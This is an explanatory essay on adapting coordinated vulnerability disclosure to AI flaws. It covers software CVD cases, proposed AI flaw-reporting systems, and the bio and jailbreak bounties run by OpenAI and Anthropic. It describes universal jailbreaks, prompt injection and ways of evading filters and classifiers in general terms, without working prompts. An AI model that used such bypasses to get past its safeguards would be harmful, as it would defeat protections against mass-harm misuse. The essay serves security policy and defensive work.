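# Coordinated disclosure of AI flaws and the handling of hazardous findings

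## How software flaws are disclosed, and what differs in AI

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means privately telling a product's maker about a security flaw, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. Software security has worked this way for about thirty years, and several governments now require it. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee noted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act obliges software manufacturers to adopt the practice. Since 2024 researchers, AI developers and governments have tried to apply it to AI systems, but it fits them awkwardly. An outsider who reports a problem with an AI model may have found a leaked password, a biased answer or real help with a biological weapon, and software security developed its rules only for problems like the leaked password.

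### One bug, from discovery to public notice

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization (together often called triage), remediation, public awareness and deployment. CERT/CC helps people who find flaws deal with software makers. The process involves a finder, a reporter (usually the finder), a vendor who makes the software, a deployer who runs it, and sometimes a coordinator.

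A bug in React, a widely used library for building websites, went through all of this in less than a week. Lachlan Davidson found that a stranger with no account could run code on servers that used certain React features. According to React's (2025) timeline, Davidson reported the bug on 29 November 2025 through the bug bounty of Meta, where React began. Meta's security researchers confirmed it the next day. By 1 December there was a fix, and the React team spent the next two days working privately with hosting companies and other open-source projects to test it and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December, after a four-day embargo (the agreed period of secrecy), the team released the fix and announced the bug as CVE-2025-55182, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 10.0 out of 10.

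Even then, the React team held back the technical details until the fix had spread. Davidson (2025) also withheld his exploit, explaining in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that he was giving people time to patch. About 30 hours later, a genuine exploit was circulating, and he released his own. Withholding the details also had a drawback, because fake exploits spread in the meantime, and Davidson worried that people who tested their systems with them would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

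Attackers needed less time than that. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted break-ins within hours of the announcement. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's coordination centre, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several groups exploited the same flaw in quick succession and, among other things, defaced a website. The private coordination with hosting and firewall companies on 1 and 2 December probably helped most in those hours. Davidson credits it with protecting vulnerable customers from the moment of the announcement, including some who had not yet patched.

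### The coordinator, the catalogue, the score and the bounty

React had one obvious maker, which answered within a day. A coordinator helps when the maker does not answer or when there are dozens of makers. CERT/CC first checks a report and decides whether to take it on. It turns away some valid reports because they are minor or it lacks the staff. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor, sets a publication date, helps develop and test the patch, and warns downstream vendors, whose products contain the faulty code. The vendor and the finder usually see a draft of the public notice a week or two before publication. If the vendor does not respond, CERT/CC warns the downstream vendors itself, sends a reminder and publishes anyway. The finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

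A fault called MadeYouReset shows why a coordinating body is useful. It allowed attackers to overload web servers and affected many separate implementations of HTTP/2, one of the protocols that carry web traffic. Researchers at Tel Aviv University made it public on 13 August 2025. Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *MadeYouReset* that their company, Cloudflare, had known about the fault since May and had already confirmed that its own systems were safe. CERT/CC published a notice covering the whole family of affected products. Without a shared channel, the researchers would have had to find out for themselves who ran vulnerable code and write to each of them.

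CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days between the initial report of a flaw and its public disclosure, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC considers this deadline already tough for a large organization and thinks a shorter one would not produce faster fixes. It argues against waiting indefinitely because, in its experience, finders who see no responsible route to publication often go public on their own to pressure the vendor into acting, sometimes with a working exploit. CERT/CC shortens the period when there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw and lengthens it when a fix requires changing a technical standard.

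The US government recently added its own coordination effort, a vulnerability clearinghouse named Gold Eagle. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the official promises were overblown, but said the clearinghouse could help organizations decide what to patch first.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which dates from 1999, helps people know they are talking about the same bug. It has one record per vulnerability, as the CVE Program's *About CVE* explains. By its 25th anniversary, the program had more than 400 partner organizations in 40 countries that could assign CVE numbers. The React case shows the value and limits of the one-record rule. Next.js, a popular framework, carries its own copy of React's code, so many automated tools did not recognise it as vulnerable. Its makers published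 a second number to reach its users, and the catalogue then marked that number as a duplicate. Davidson thought the marking was technically correct but the second number was still justified.

Once a bug has a CVE number, someone has to decide how urgently to fix it. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported that the year's new entries had passed 100,000 by November, and no organization can treat every one as an emergency. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each on a scale from 0 to 10. The score measures severity, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that it is not a measure of risk. For example, a flaw rated 6 in software that a hospital depends on may matter more than one rated 10 in software that nobody uses.

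According to OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, people who find flaws have incentives not to report them, sometimes including cash. A bug bounty counters these incentives by paying for reports, and its written scope specifies which products finders may test and how. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, observed that many AI companies' bounties pay for conventional security holes but exclude bias or misinformation, and that Anthropic's bounty for model safety was open by invitation only.

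### Why embargoes are getting shorter

An embargo keeps a bug secret so that it can be fixed before attackers find it, but AI has made it more likely that attackers will find it first. Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a bug and users another 30 to install the fix. In November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced a flat 90-day limit with almost no exceptions, falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The extra 30 days were no longer useful because attackers with language models can work out a bug from its patch almost immediately. The team also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

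Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the AI developer's own disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious bugs and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Its researchers were seeing separate parties find the same bug more often. Anthropic also acknowledged that some serious reports had remained unpublished past the old 90-day limit.

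The two policies treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that it should not affect the deadline, since attackers are no more likely to notice a severe bug than a mild one. That is true, but a severe bug does more harm for each day it stays exposed if an attacker finds it, so Anthropic's separate deadlines make sense. Project Zero's gradual schedule came out of talks with vendors, who feared that a sudden cut would leave attackers with a stock of unfixed bugs. These policies concern flaws that AI helps people find in ordinary software. Flaws in the behaviour of AI models raise other difficulties, starting with vocabulary.

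### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term, for any conditions or behaviour of an AI system that allow a breach of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An "incident" is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened. Their table defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second.

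It helps to reserve "vulnerability" for a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For example, a shop's chatbot has a vulnerability if it will give customers' addresses to anyone who phrases the question cleverly. An incident occurs when someone obtains the addresses this way. A chatbot that sometimes gets medicine doses wrong also has a flaw, which a safety engineer would call a hazard, but no attacker needs to be involved.

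Cattell and colleagues define a flaw differently, as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. A referee can check a reported flaw against that statement. The definition also gives the developer a good deal of power, because a vague or narrow statement of scope means fewer things can count as flaws. Because the FLARE-AI definition includes "unwritten" policies, a reporter can raise a harm that nobody thought to write a rule about, but this leads to more argument over whether the rule exists.

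### What changes when the product is an AI model

The existing system for disclosing software flaws also works for flaws in the code around an AI model. The CVE catalogue, for example, has entries for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two software libraries used to build models. Problems arise when the flaw is in the model's own behavior.

A language model's behaviour is probabilistic. Davidson's bug was present in React 19.2.0 and gone in 19.2.1, but a language model may give a harmful answer once in ten tries or once in ten thousand, and people expect it to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where one missed email is hardly worth reporting but an easy, repeatable way past the filter is. There are also failures that a developer cannot accept even once. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore want reports about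 a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. Results are also harder to reproduce. Most people reach a model through a company's servers and cannot see which version they are using, so once the company changes the model, a finder may be unable to show that the flaw existed.

People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Meta readily accepted that strangers should not be able to run code on other people's servers, but a claim that a model treats one group unfairly is harder to settle. The sample behind the claim may be skewed, or the developer may dismiss a sound report by citing overall statistics that no outsider can check. Cattell and colleagues argue that the public loses either way, since a bad report erodes trust in a system that works and wrongly rejecting a sound one leaves a real fault in place. They propose an independent panel to settle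 such disputes, and organizers tried one at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. The CVE catalogue offers little help because its definition of a vulnerability requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which most complaints of bias do not involve. Even a clear security flaw can be left out of the catalogue. When researchers found a way to fool a malware detector made by the company Cylance, CERT/CC published a notice about it, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

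A single AI flaw can affect many companies' products. Longpre and Appel call a flaw "transferable" when it appears in one developer's model and often works on others too. Software flaws can also affect many products, as MadeYouReset did, but those products all implemented the same public protocol, so it was possible to list them. Companies don't always tell the public when they build AI models into products, so nobody can be sure who needs a warning. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. If a finder tells only one company, and that company publishes the flaw after fixing its own model, users of other affected models are exposed.

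Finally, an AI flaw may have no clean fix. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, altering its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible remedies. All are slower and less certain than installing a new version of React, and a developer can make some flaws rarer but not eliminate them. CVD assumes that a fix will eventually make publication safe, which may never fully happen for an AI model.

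### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

Knowledge of most flaws can at worst help someone abuse the affected product, but the details of a hazardous finding could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological or chemical weapon or a major cyberattack. This use of "hazardous" is narrower than in safety engineering, where a hazard can be as minor as a wet floor. Discussions of hazardous findings often conflate a capability, a bypass and an output, which are better treated separately.

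A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would let an attacker do more than existing tools allow. A finder can usually describe the capability in general terms, for example that the model can guide a novice past a difficult stage of laboratory work, without revealing much useful detail. Even so, an attacker would learn which model to try. Only the developer can do much about the capability, by strengthening safeguards, restricting access or retraining the model. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

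A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It comes closest to a software vulnerability, because others can reuse it and the developer can try to block it. Its severity depends on what the model can do without those safeguards. The same method might produce rude text from a weak model and far more harmful output from a strong one.

A hazardous output is dangerous text or a dangerous file that a model has produced. When a vendor patches a software bug, the exploit stops working on every updated machine, but a usable set of weapon instructions works just as well after the developer has fixed the model that produced it. Every copy therefore adds risk, including the one attached to the report. The closest thing to an established practice concerns sexual abuse images of children, where the law may forbid even possessing the evidence or sending it to the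 developer. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people of this, and their own form directs such reports to the proper authorities. The comparison with weapon instructions is loose, because possessing the images may itself be a crime, while the danger of the instructions lies in what someone does with them.

A single round of testing can produce a jailbreak, the answer it elicited, and, from that answer, some evidence of what the model can do. The developer needs to know the jailbreak to block it. An expert may need to see part of the answer to judge whether it is accurate. Hardly anyone else needs the jailbreak or the answer, but many people have an interest in knowing that the model has the capability.

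AI reports therefore vary widely. A biased output calls for statistics and open debate, and secrecy does little good because the people affected need to know about the bias to adjust how they use the system. A data leak calls for a fast private report and a fix before any publicity, much as in ordinary software, because early details would expose the people whose data the system holds. If a system gives a weapons-relevant answer, the finder should share the text with as few people as possible, and it may never be safe to publish.

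There are four main views on where such reports should go and who may learn what is in them. Longpre and Appel want a single Disclosure Coordination Center to receive AI flaw reports of every kind and pass each one to all the developers and agencies it concerns. Others want finders to report dangerous findings privately to the developer, arguing that the developer is the one able to change the model and that every additional reader adds risk. A third group wants a government-run or government-backed clearinghouse to collect reports and pass them to those who can act. A fourth would publish by default and withhold only the details that could help someone do mass harm.

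## The case for one shared disclosure system for all AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues report that complaints about AI systems usually reach developers through social media, press coverage, lawsuits and public pressure, generally after someone has been harmed. Journalists at ProPublica, for example, uncovered racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it offered evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles word for word, and it had the money and readership to get attention. A small publisher with the same evidence would have had a harder time. A formal disclosure system would let people report a flaw without a newspaper or legal team behind them.

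Supporters want a single system for all AI flaws because people who find a flaw often cannot tell what type it is or whom it affects. In the survey behind their FLARE-AI form, Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of reports. OpenAI has one form for objectionable content and another for security holes, and some problems fit both. Even experienced AI researchers did not know where to send reports, and some people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

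Separate channels also make patterns harder to see. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted gave the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with its users. It may look trivial in any one conversation but still do serious damage across millions. Someone who reads one report at a time is unlikely to notice that damage.

### Settling disputes between finder and developer

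In software, a finder whose report the vendor rejects can publish it and try to persuade everyone else. This works for a bug like Davidson's because any competent engineer can check it by running the exploit. But it works badly for complaints of bias, which outsiders cannot easily check. Cattell and colleagues' framework, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, therefore adds a written standard for judging reports and a panel that hears appeals.

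The standard is an extended model card, a document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The card's "intent" part gives a mission statement and, where possible, measurable targets. The maker of a malware detector might commit to flagging no more than one harmless file in a thousand and missing no more than one malicious file in ten, for every customer with over 100 machines. The "scope" part lists known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year.

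The card describes the whole system, not just the model inside it, which affects what people can report. A language model may produce hate speech when used alone, and its developer can admit this on the model's card. If the developer then adds a filter and states on the system's card that the product blocks hate speech, any hate speech that gets through is a flaw.

A finder submits the inputs, the outputs and an explanation of how they contradict the card. One example is enough to file a report. The developer first checks whether the examples show what the finder claims, then whether the behaviour breaches the card. It can reject the report at either stage, or ask for more data if the sample looks unrepresentative. The finder can appeal any rejection to the panel.

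Appeals matter most when the developer holds the only evidence. Suppose a finder claims that a hiring model disadvantages older applicants, and the developer replies that its full records show no such disadvantage but are too sensitive to release. The finder has no way to check this, but panel members could inspect the records in private. If they find nothing that refutes the claim, the panel recognises the flaw and the developer is expected to start work on it.

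Software has precedents for this. The CVE program has an organization that handles disputes over catalogue entries, and the bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne both offer a form of appeal or mediation. But the CVE program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product, while this panel would have to interpret a different document for each system, written by one of the parties to the dispute.

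Some of those documents would contain promises that are hard to keep exactly. A developer might promise in an image generator's card that it will show people in each profession at the demographic rates of the United States. If the rates are slightly off, the developer has technically broken its promise, but Cattell and colleagues would let the panel decline to recognise the flaw when the error is within industry standards. Promises can also conflict. The developer of a moderation system may promise both political neutrality and consistent enforcement of its rules. If one political group breaks the rules far more often, consistent enforcement will penalise that group more, and the developer could penalise the groups equally only by enforcing the rules inconsistently.

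A panel that rules on such cases is making policy, so people who dislike its rulings will want to know who appointed it. Cattell and colleagues suggest using the expert panels that policymakers already plan to set up for AI audits. They expect these panels to have few cases to decide, because finders and vendors settle most software reports between themselves. This is probably too optimistic, since finders and vendors seldom disagree about whether a software bug exists but will often disagree about whether a system is biased.

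After a developer accepts a report, the system would keep the examples and run them again on later versions of the model, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next. This part of the framework is less contentious and would be useful even without a panel.

The trial at DEF CON in 2024 tested much of the process. Participants received a detailed model card, gathered statistical evidence with Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and submitted their reports through a dedicated platform. Vendors responded, and independent experts mediated disputes. Longpre and colleagues believe the event showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. It is good evidence that people can carry out the steps, but much weaker evidence of how a company would behave if a panel ruled against an important commercial product, since the vendors had chosen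 to take part. Cattell and colleagues leave implementation to vendors and assume that vendors will want to hear about flaws before anyone exploits them.

### Reports, programmes and a coordination center

A panel can settle a dispute between a finder and one developer, but it does not get the report to anyone else. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem, among others. Its 34 authors came from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. In a 2025 talk with the same title, Longpre said outsiders are needed mainly because AI systems can go wrong in so many ways, and so many people around the world use them, that a company's own staff cannot find every flaw.

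The authors saw three obstacles: AI researchers had no habit of reporting flaws, developers offered few ways to receive reports, and outside testers had no legal protection. To encourage reporting, they proposed a standard flaw report. According to Longpre and Appel, it covers the system involved, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates, with tags to help the recipient decide what is urgent. An accompanying checklist sets out how outside testers can do research in good faith and report the results responsibly.

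They also asked every developer to run a proper disclosure programme. Many companies publish only an email address, which makes it hard to report a flaw anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduces and fixes it. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd already let people do both. A programme's rules should cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and include a safe harbor for testers who follow them. Bounties for these broader kinds of flaw would give people a reason to look for them.

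The most ambitious proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive the standard reports, triage them and send them to everyone who needed to act. Longpre and Appel list possible recipients, including data providers, model developers, services that host models, companies that build apps on them, and government agencies. The public would find out last, after a delay.

### What the center would do with a transferable flaw

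Suppose a researcher finds that certain requests make one company's chatbot reveal private details from another user's conversation, and suspects that rival chatbots have the same flaw. Without a central place to report the flaw, the researcher has to work out which other companies might be affected and report to each one. Longpre and colleagues say that AI researchers have come to them with this problem several times. The reporting forms vary widely in length. One run by MITRE, a nonprofit that manages the CVE catalogue, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form had seven. Many people would give up after filling in one or two forms.

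With a center, the researcher would file one report. Staff would look for other models likely to have the flaw, then contact their developers, the hosting services and the makers of affected apps. Each could start testing and preparing a fix during the same period of secrecy. A competitor might also be more willing to accept a report from a neutral body than from the company whose model was first found to have the flaw. That company would not have to decide how much to tell a rival.

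This coordination would help prevent one company from publishing while others are still exposed. But a single embargo tends to last as long as the slowest participant needs. Longpre and Appel would have the center set the delay for sensitive flaws and help handle requests to extend it. CERT/CC's 45-day default is less negotiable. A finder may prefer that, since a vendor then has little to gain from asking for more time, but 45 days may be unrealistic for a flaw that requires several companies to retrain their models.

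Longpre and Appel's provisions for sensitive flaws mostly concern when to disclose them. Delay is not enough for a hazardous finding such as a set of weapon instructions, which stays dangerous however long it is withheld, so the center would also have to control who saw it.

Even before publication, the full list of recipients is too broad for hazardous findings. The maker of a recipe app built on an affected model has no use for a dangerous answer about a pathogen, but it may need to know that the model has a serious flaw and that an update is coming. The center could send the developer the full report and the app maker only a warning. FLARE-AI, the working system that grew out of the 2025 proposal, allows for this separation by giving developers full technical details and incident databases only public information.

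The center would also have less leverage over developers when a finding is hazardous. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that outside disclosure made software companies release patches much faster, presumably in part because vendors know the flaw will become public whether or not they act. The center cannot sensibly threaten to publish details that would help someone make a weapon. It could still announce that a developer had failed to fix a serious flaw, but that would put less pressure on the developer than a deadline for publishing how the flaw works.

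AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* proposes an independent body with a narrower scope, dealing only with jailbreaks. This body would assess each submission, warn the affected companies and agree on a reasonable publication plan with the researcher. According to the essay, developers often provide no way to report jailbreaks, and those that do usually impose overly broad confidentiality agreements and grade reports by criteria that outsiders cannot see. Jailbreak specialists would probably judge submissions better than general staff would. But a specialized body would add another reporting channel, and finders would again have to work out where to send their reports.

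### CERT/CC's experience with AI cases

CERT/CC already does for software much of what the proposed center would do for AI, and its experience shows where existing methods carry over. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) warned that some questions about flaws in machine learning might require a new approach to vulnerability management, new automated reasoning tools, or both. CERT/CC's parent institute decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team's job was to develop methods for responding to AI incidents and to coordinate the wider community's response.

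Three early cases suggest that established methods work best when the AI flaw leads to a familiar security failure. One concerned LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. An attacker could write text that made the application run code on its host computer. The flaw received a CVE number, which makes sense because any organization would object to strangers running code on its machines, whether they got in through a language model or a web form.

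The second case, a flaw in the security company Proofpoint's email filter, was harder to assess. The filter revealed information about how it scored messages, which an attacker could use to train a copy and then search for messages that would get past the original. According to Cattell and colleagues, this became the first CVE entry for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, and the remedy was to reveal less information. An attacker would have needed a great many messages and their scores to make a useful copy, so people could reasonably disagree about how serious the flaw was.

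The third case was the flaw in Cylance's malware detector. It could also let malicious material through but, unlike Proofpoint's flaw, never received a CVE number. Cattell and colleagues attributed the difficulty to a lack of precedent. A shared system would at least let people build up precedents in one place.

Lauren McIlvenny, who leads Carnegie Mellon's AI response team and advised the FLARE-AI project, described a more common problem in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. She said people often report a flaw to a single vendor without checking whether other vendors, or companies that build on their models, have the same weakness. She also thinks many AI flaws have gone unreported. She is promoting a system she helped design, but her account fits what Longpre and colleagues heard from researchers.

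Her team and CERT/CC can now receive FLARE-AI reports through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for software cases. They review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and other companies. They can also publish a notice and assign a CVE number. Transferable security flaws therefore already have a reporting channel, but biased answers have no equivalent because CERT/CC's own form accepts only vulnerabilities.

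CERT/CC's form also includes a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's included one, although recipients and coordinators regard the answer as critical for deciding what to handle first.

Workload may be the biggest practical obstacle to extending this service to every type of AI flaw. CERT/CC already turns away some valid software reports for lack of staff. AI products have billions of users, most of whom have seen one give a bad answer. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues that a system could fill up with reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt. They suggested using software to group reports with similar meanings. Staff would then have fewer reports to read, but someone would still have to decide whether similar reports described the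 same flaw.

### Whether a developer can define its flaws away

A developer can reduce the number of valid reports by promising less, as Cattell and colleagues acknowledge. The French company Mistral released a model for others to adapt and build into their own products, and its sparse model card states the purpose so loosely that many possible reports would not be valid. Narrow limits are sometimes reasonable. Microsoft's bounty, for example, excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, unless the attack reaches other users' privileged information. But if the card for a popular chatbot said only that it generated text, someone who found a flaw would have almost nothing to cite in a report.

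The framework addresses this with a "common use" clause. The developer, or eventually an independent body, would set a threshold, such as a certain percentage of users, and review every few months how people use the model. Any use above the threshold would fall within the card's scope, even if the developer never intended it. For example, if many people began asking a general chatbot for medical advice, the developer could no longer reject reports of dangerous advice on the grounds that the chatbot was not designed for medical use.

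The panel could also consider a report about a common use before the developer updated the card. After assessing the harm and consulting the developer, it could recommend accepting the report, suggest temporary protections or decide that the problem deserved public disclosure despite being out of scope. This would be a check on a developer that writes an evasive card, as long as the panel can find out how people use the product. At first the panel would have to rely heavily on the developer, which holds the usage data and would be responsible for identifying common uses.

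The gap is more serious for uses that are rare and very dangerous. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, so that use would never pass a popularity threshold. In the procedure Cattell and colleagues describe, the panel considers how severe the harm is only after deciding that the use is common. A developer that left weapons out of its card could therefore avoid a report about them. The authors could fix this by letting the panel consider severe harm even when few people are likely to cause it.

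A broader definition of a flaw would avoid much of the problem. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* quotes CERT/CC's definition of a software vulnerability, which covers violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy". FLARE-AI's definition also includes unwritten policies, which software security has long relied on. For example, a bug in React that let strangers run code on other people's servers counted as a vulnerability whether or not React's developers had promised in writing to prevent it. Similarly, if a chatbot helps someone with a weapon, that should count as a flaw even without a written promise that it would refuse.

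Implicit policies are harder to agree on when a report concerns politics or fairness, so Cattell and colleagues' panel would be most useful there. The two proposals work better together. A finder could report anything that appeared to break a written or unwritten rule, and the panel could decide cases where the developer denied that the rule existed. The developer's card would still count as evidence, but an omission from it would no longer be enough to decide the case.

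### Whether a central store would be too tempting a target

A center that received reports from across the industry would hold a list of unfixed flaws. A criminal group or an intelligence service that broke in could learn how to attack many products at once. Longpre and colleagues recognise this risk, and also that someone could misuse the system for distributing reports if it lacked proper access controls.

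FLARE-AI does without a central store of reports, so someone who broke into the service would not find an archive of old ones. A finder can write a report and download it without leaving a copy on the server, then choose which organizations should receive it. This control may reassure finders who do not trust a particular developer or government.

This removes one target, but each recipient still has to keep its own copy. A finder who sends a report to ten organizations relies on the security of all ten, and the least secure may be a small company with a shared inbox. The staff of a well-protected center could instead show each organization only the part it needed. Whether that would be safer depends on the center's security and on how many full copies the finder would otherwise have sent.

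Without a store, the system also loses some of the coordination that Longpre and Appel wanted. Someone has to keep track of who has received a report, who has fixed the flaw and when the embargo ends. FLARE-AI leaves this to the finder or to a recipient such as CERT/CC, which keeps records of its cases. In software, people have accepted the risk of letting a coordinator hold details of unfixed flaws because otherwise each finder would have to manage dozens of vendors alone.

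The risk is greater for AI if its flaws stay unfixed for longer than software flaws do. A software coordinator can expect most of its secrets to lose their value once users install the patches, while a store of AI flaws might contain jailbreaks that still work years later. It would make sense for the center to keep only what it needs to manage each case, and to leave hazardous outputs out of the general store. Staff could record that a model produced a dangerous answer, which developers were warned, and whether they responded, without keeping the answer itself.

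## The case for reporting dangerous findings privately to the developer

Only the developer can fix the model, and anyone else who sees a dangerous report might leak or misuse it. OpenAI and Anthropic run programs that admit very few outsiders. Vetted finders send the developer their jailbreaks and the answers those produced, and OpenAI requires them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A coordination center would have to decide which outsiders could see each dangerous report.

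The danger of publishing a flaw depends on what attackers need. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers models that might help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic assumes that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. They would therefore need a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of forbidden answers, and Anthropic thinks they would most likely get it from the internet. It expected effective universal jailbreaks to be public no more than one day in every five to ten, partly because it can often adjust its filters within ten days of learning about a new method. A finder who posts a jailbreak online lets attackers use it until Anthropic makes that adjustment.

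OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also omits details that could help attackers, and the company has not published its scenarios for new kinds of biological threat. It did share the scenarios with a few trusted outside organizations, which helped it write new tests. Developers therefore share such material with outsiders when they expect to learn from them.

Confidentiality has a cost when a jailbreak is transferable, because a finder who has signed an NDA cannot warn the other developers.

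### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI announced its first biology bounty on 17 July 2025 in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). The bounty covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks by itself. Participants tried to make the agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answered with a single prompt in a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. It could also pay smaller sums for partial success.

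The next round, for GPT-5, opened for applications on 25 August. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the number of questions and the prizes the same, but the winning prompt now also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation checks. This made the test more realistic, because OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that keeps triggering these checks.

In April 2026 OpenAI cut the test from ten questions to five. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only inside Codex Desktop, a coding application. The top prize was still $25,000, but the program no longer offered a set prize for using several prompts. The shorter test is easier to pass if its questions are as hard as the earlier ones, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI's announcements did not include the questions.

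OpenAI (2026) replaced these separate rounds with a standing private programme on 9 July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 counted. The company said it would tell participants about later changes. Researchers can now apply at any time, whereas the first round accepted applications for only twelve days.

The reward is still well below what OpenAI pays for the worst ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that exceptional findings could earn a base payment of up to $100,000, and more with bonuses. The difference may be reasonable even if it doesn't reflect possible harm, because a bounty also has to attract skilled people and compete with anyone else who might buy the finding. Anthropic watches black markets for signs that jailbreaks sell for more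 than it pays, and says it may raise its rewards if they do.

### How the rules work

OpenAI invites biology red-teamers from a trusted list and also considers applications. Red-teamers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In 2025, applicants gave their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Vetting matters because a successful participant ends up with a working jailbreak and the dangerous answers. Vetting may also keep out talented people who have no affiliation or track record.

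Because the questions are fixed, both sides know in advance what counts as success, which avoids many of the disputes that Cattell and colleagues wanted a panel to settle. Grading can also be largely automatic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for Anthropic's bounties. Anthropic first puts each question to a model without safeguards and lists the important details in its answers. A jailbroken answer passes if it scores at least half as well as those answers against the list.

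The payment rule favours jailbreaks that work on many questions, since a would-be weapon-maker could use those for weeks. In OpenAI's first three rounds, the main prize went only to the first finder. This limits the cost but gives a second person less reason to report the same method. The company would still benefit from repeat reports, because several independent discoveries would suggest that the jailbreak is easy to find.

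OpenAI's NDA covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications in those rounds. Prompts and outputs could clearly help an attacker, but knowing how many people passed or how long OpenAI took to fix a problem would help much less, so the agreement is broader than security requires. It also limits what participants can say about how the company treated them.

These bounties are a poor fit for someone who comes across a dangerous answer by accident, because that person has not applied and has probably not tried the set questions. OpenAI has separate bounties for other safety and security problems, and Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* gave an email address for reports about its existing models.

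### Anthropic's bounties and public challenge

In that announcement, from the summer of 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as CBRN weapons or cybersecurity. The programme was by invitation and ran on HackerOne. Participants tested safeguards that had not yet been released, so Anthropic could fix a weakness before the public could exploit it. OpenAI's first two rounds covered products already in use.

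The safeguards were classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking them over two months. Nobody found a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten questions. But this early version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so its success did not show that Anthropic could protect a product people would want to use.

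Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. He has a point, since an attacker may already know part of what they need. Anthropic's later bounties partly addressed his concern by paying according to the number of questions answered.

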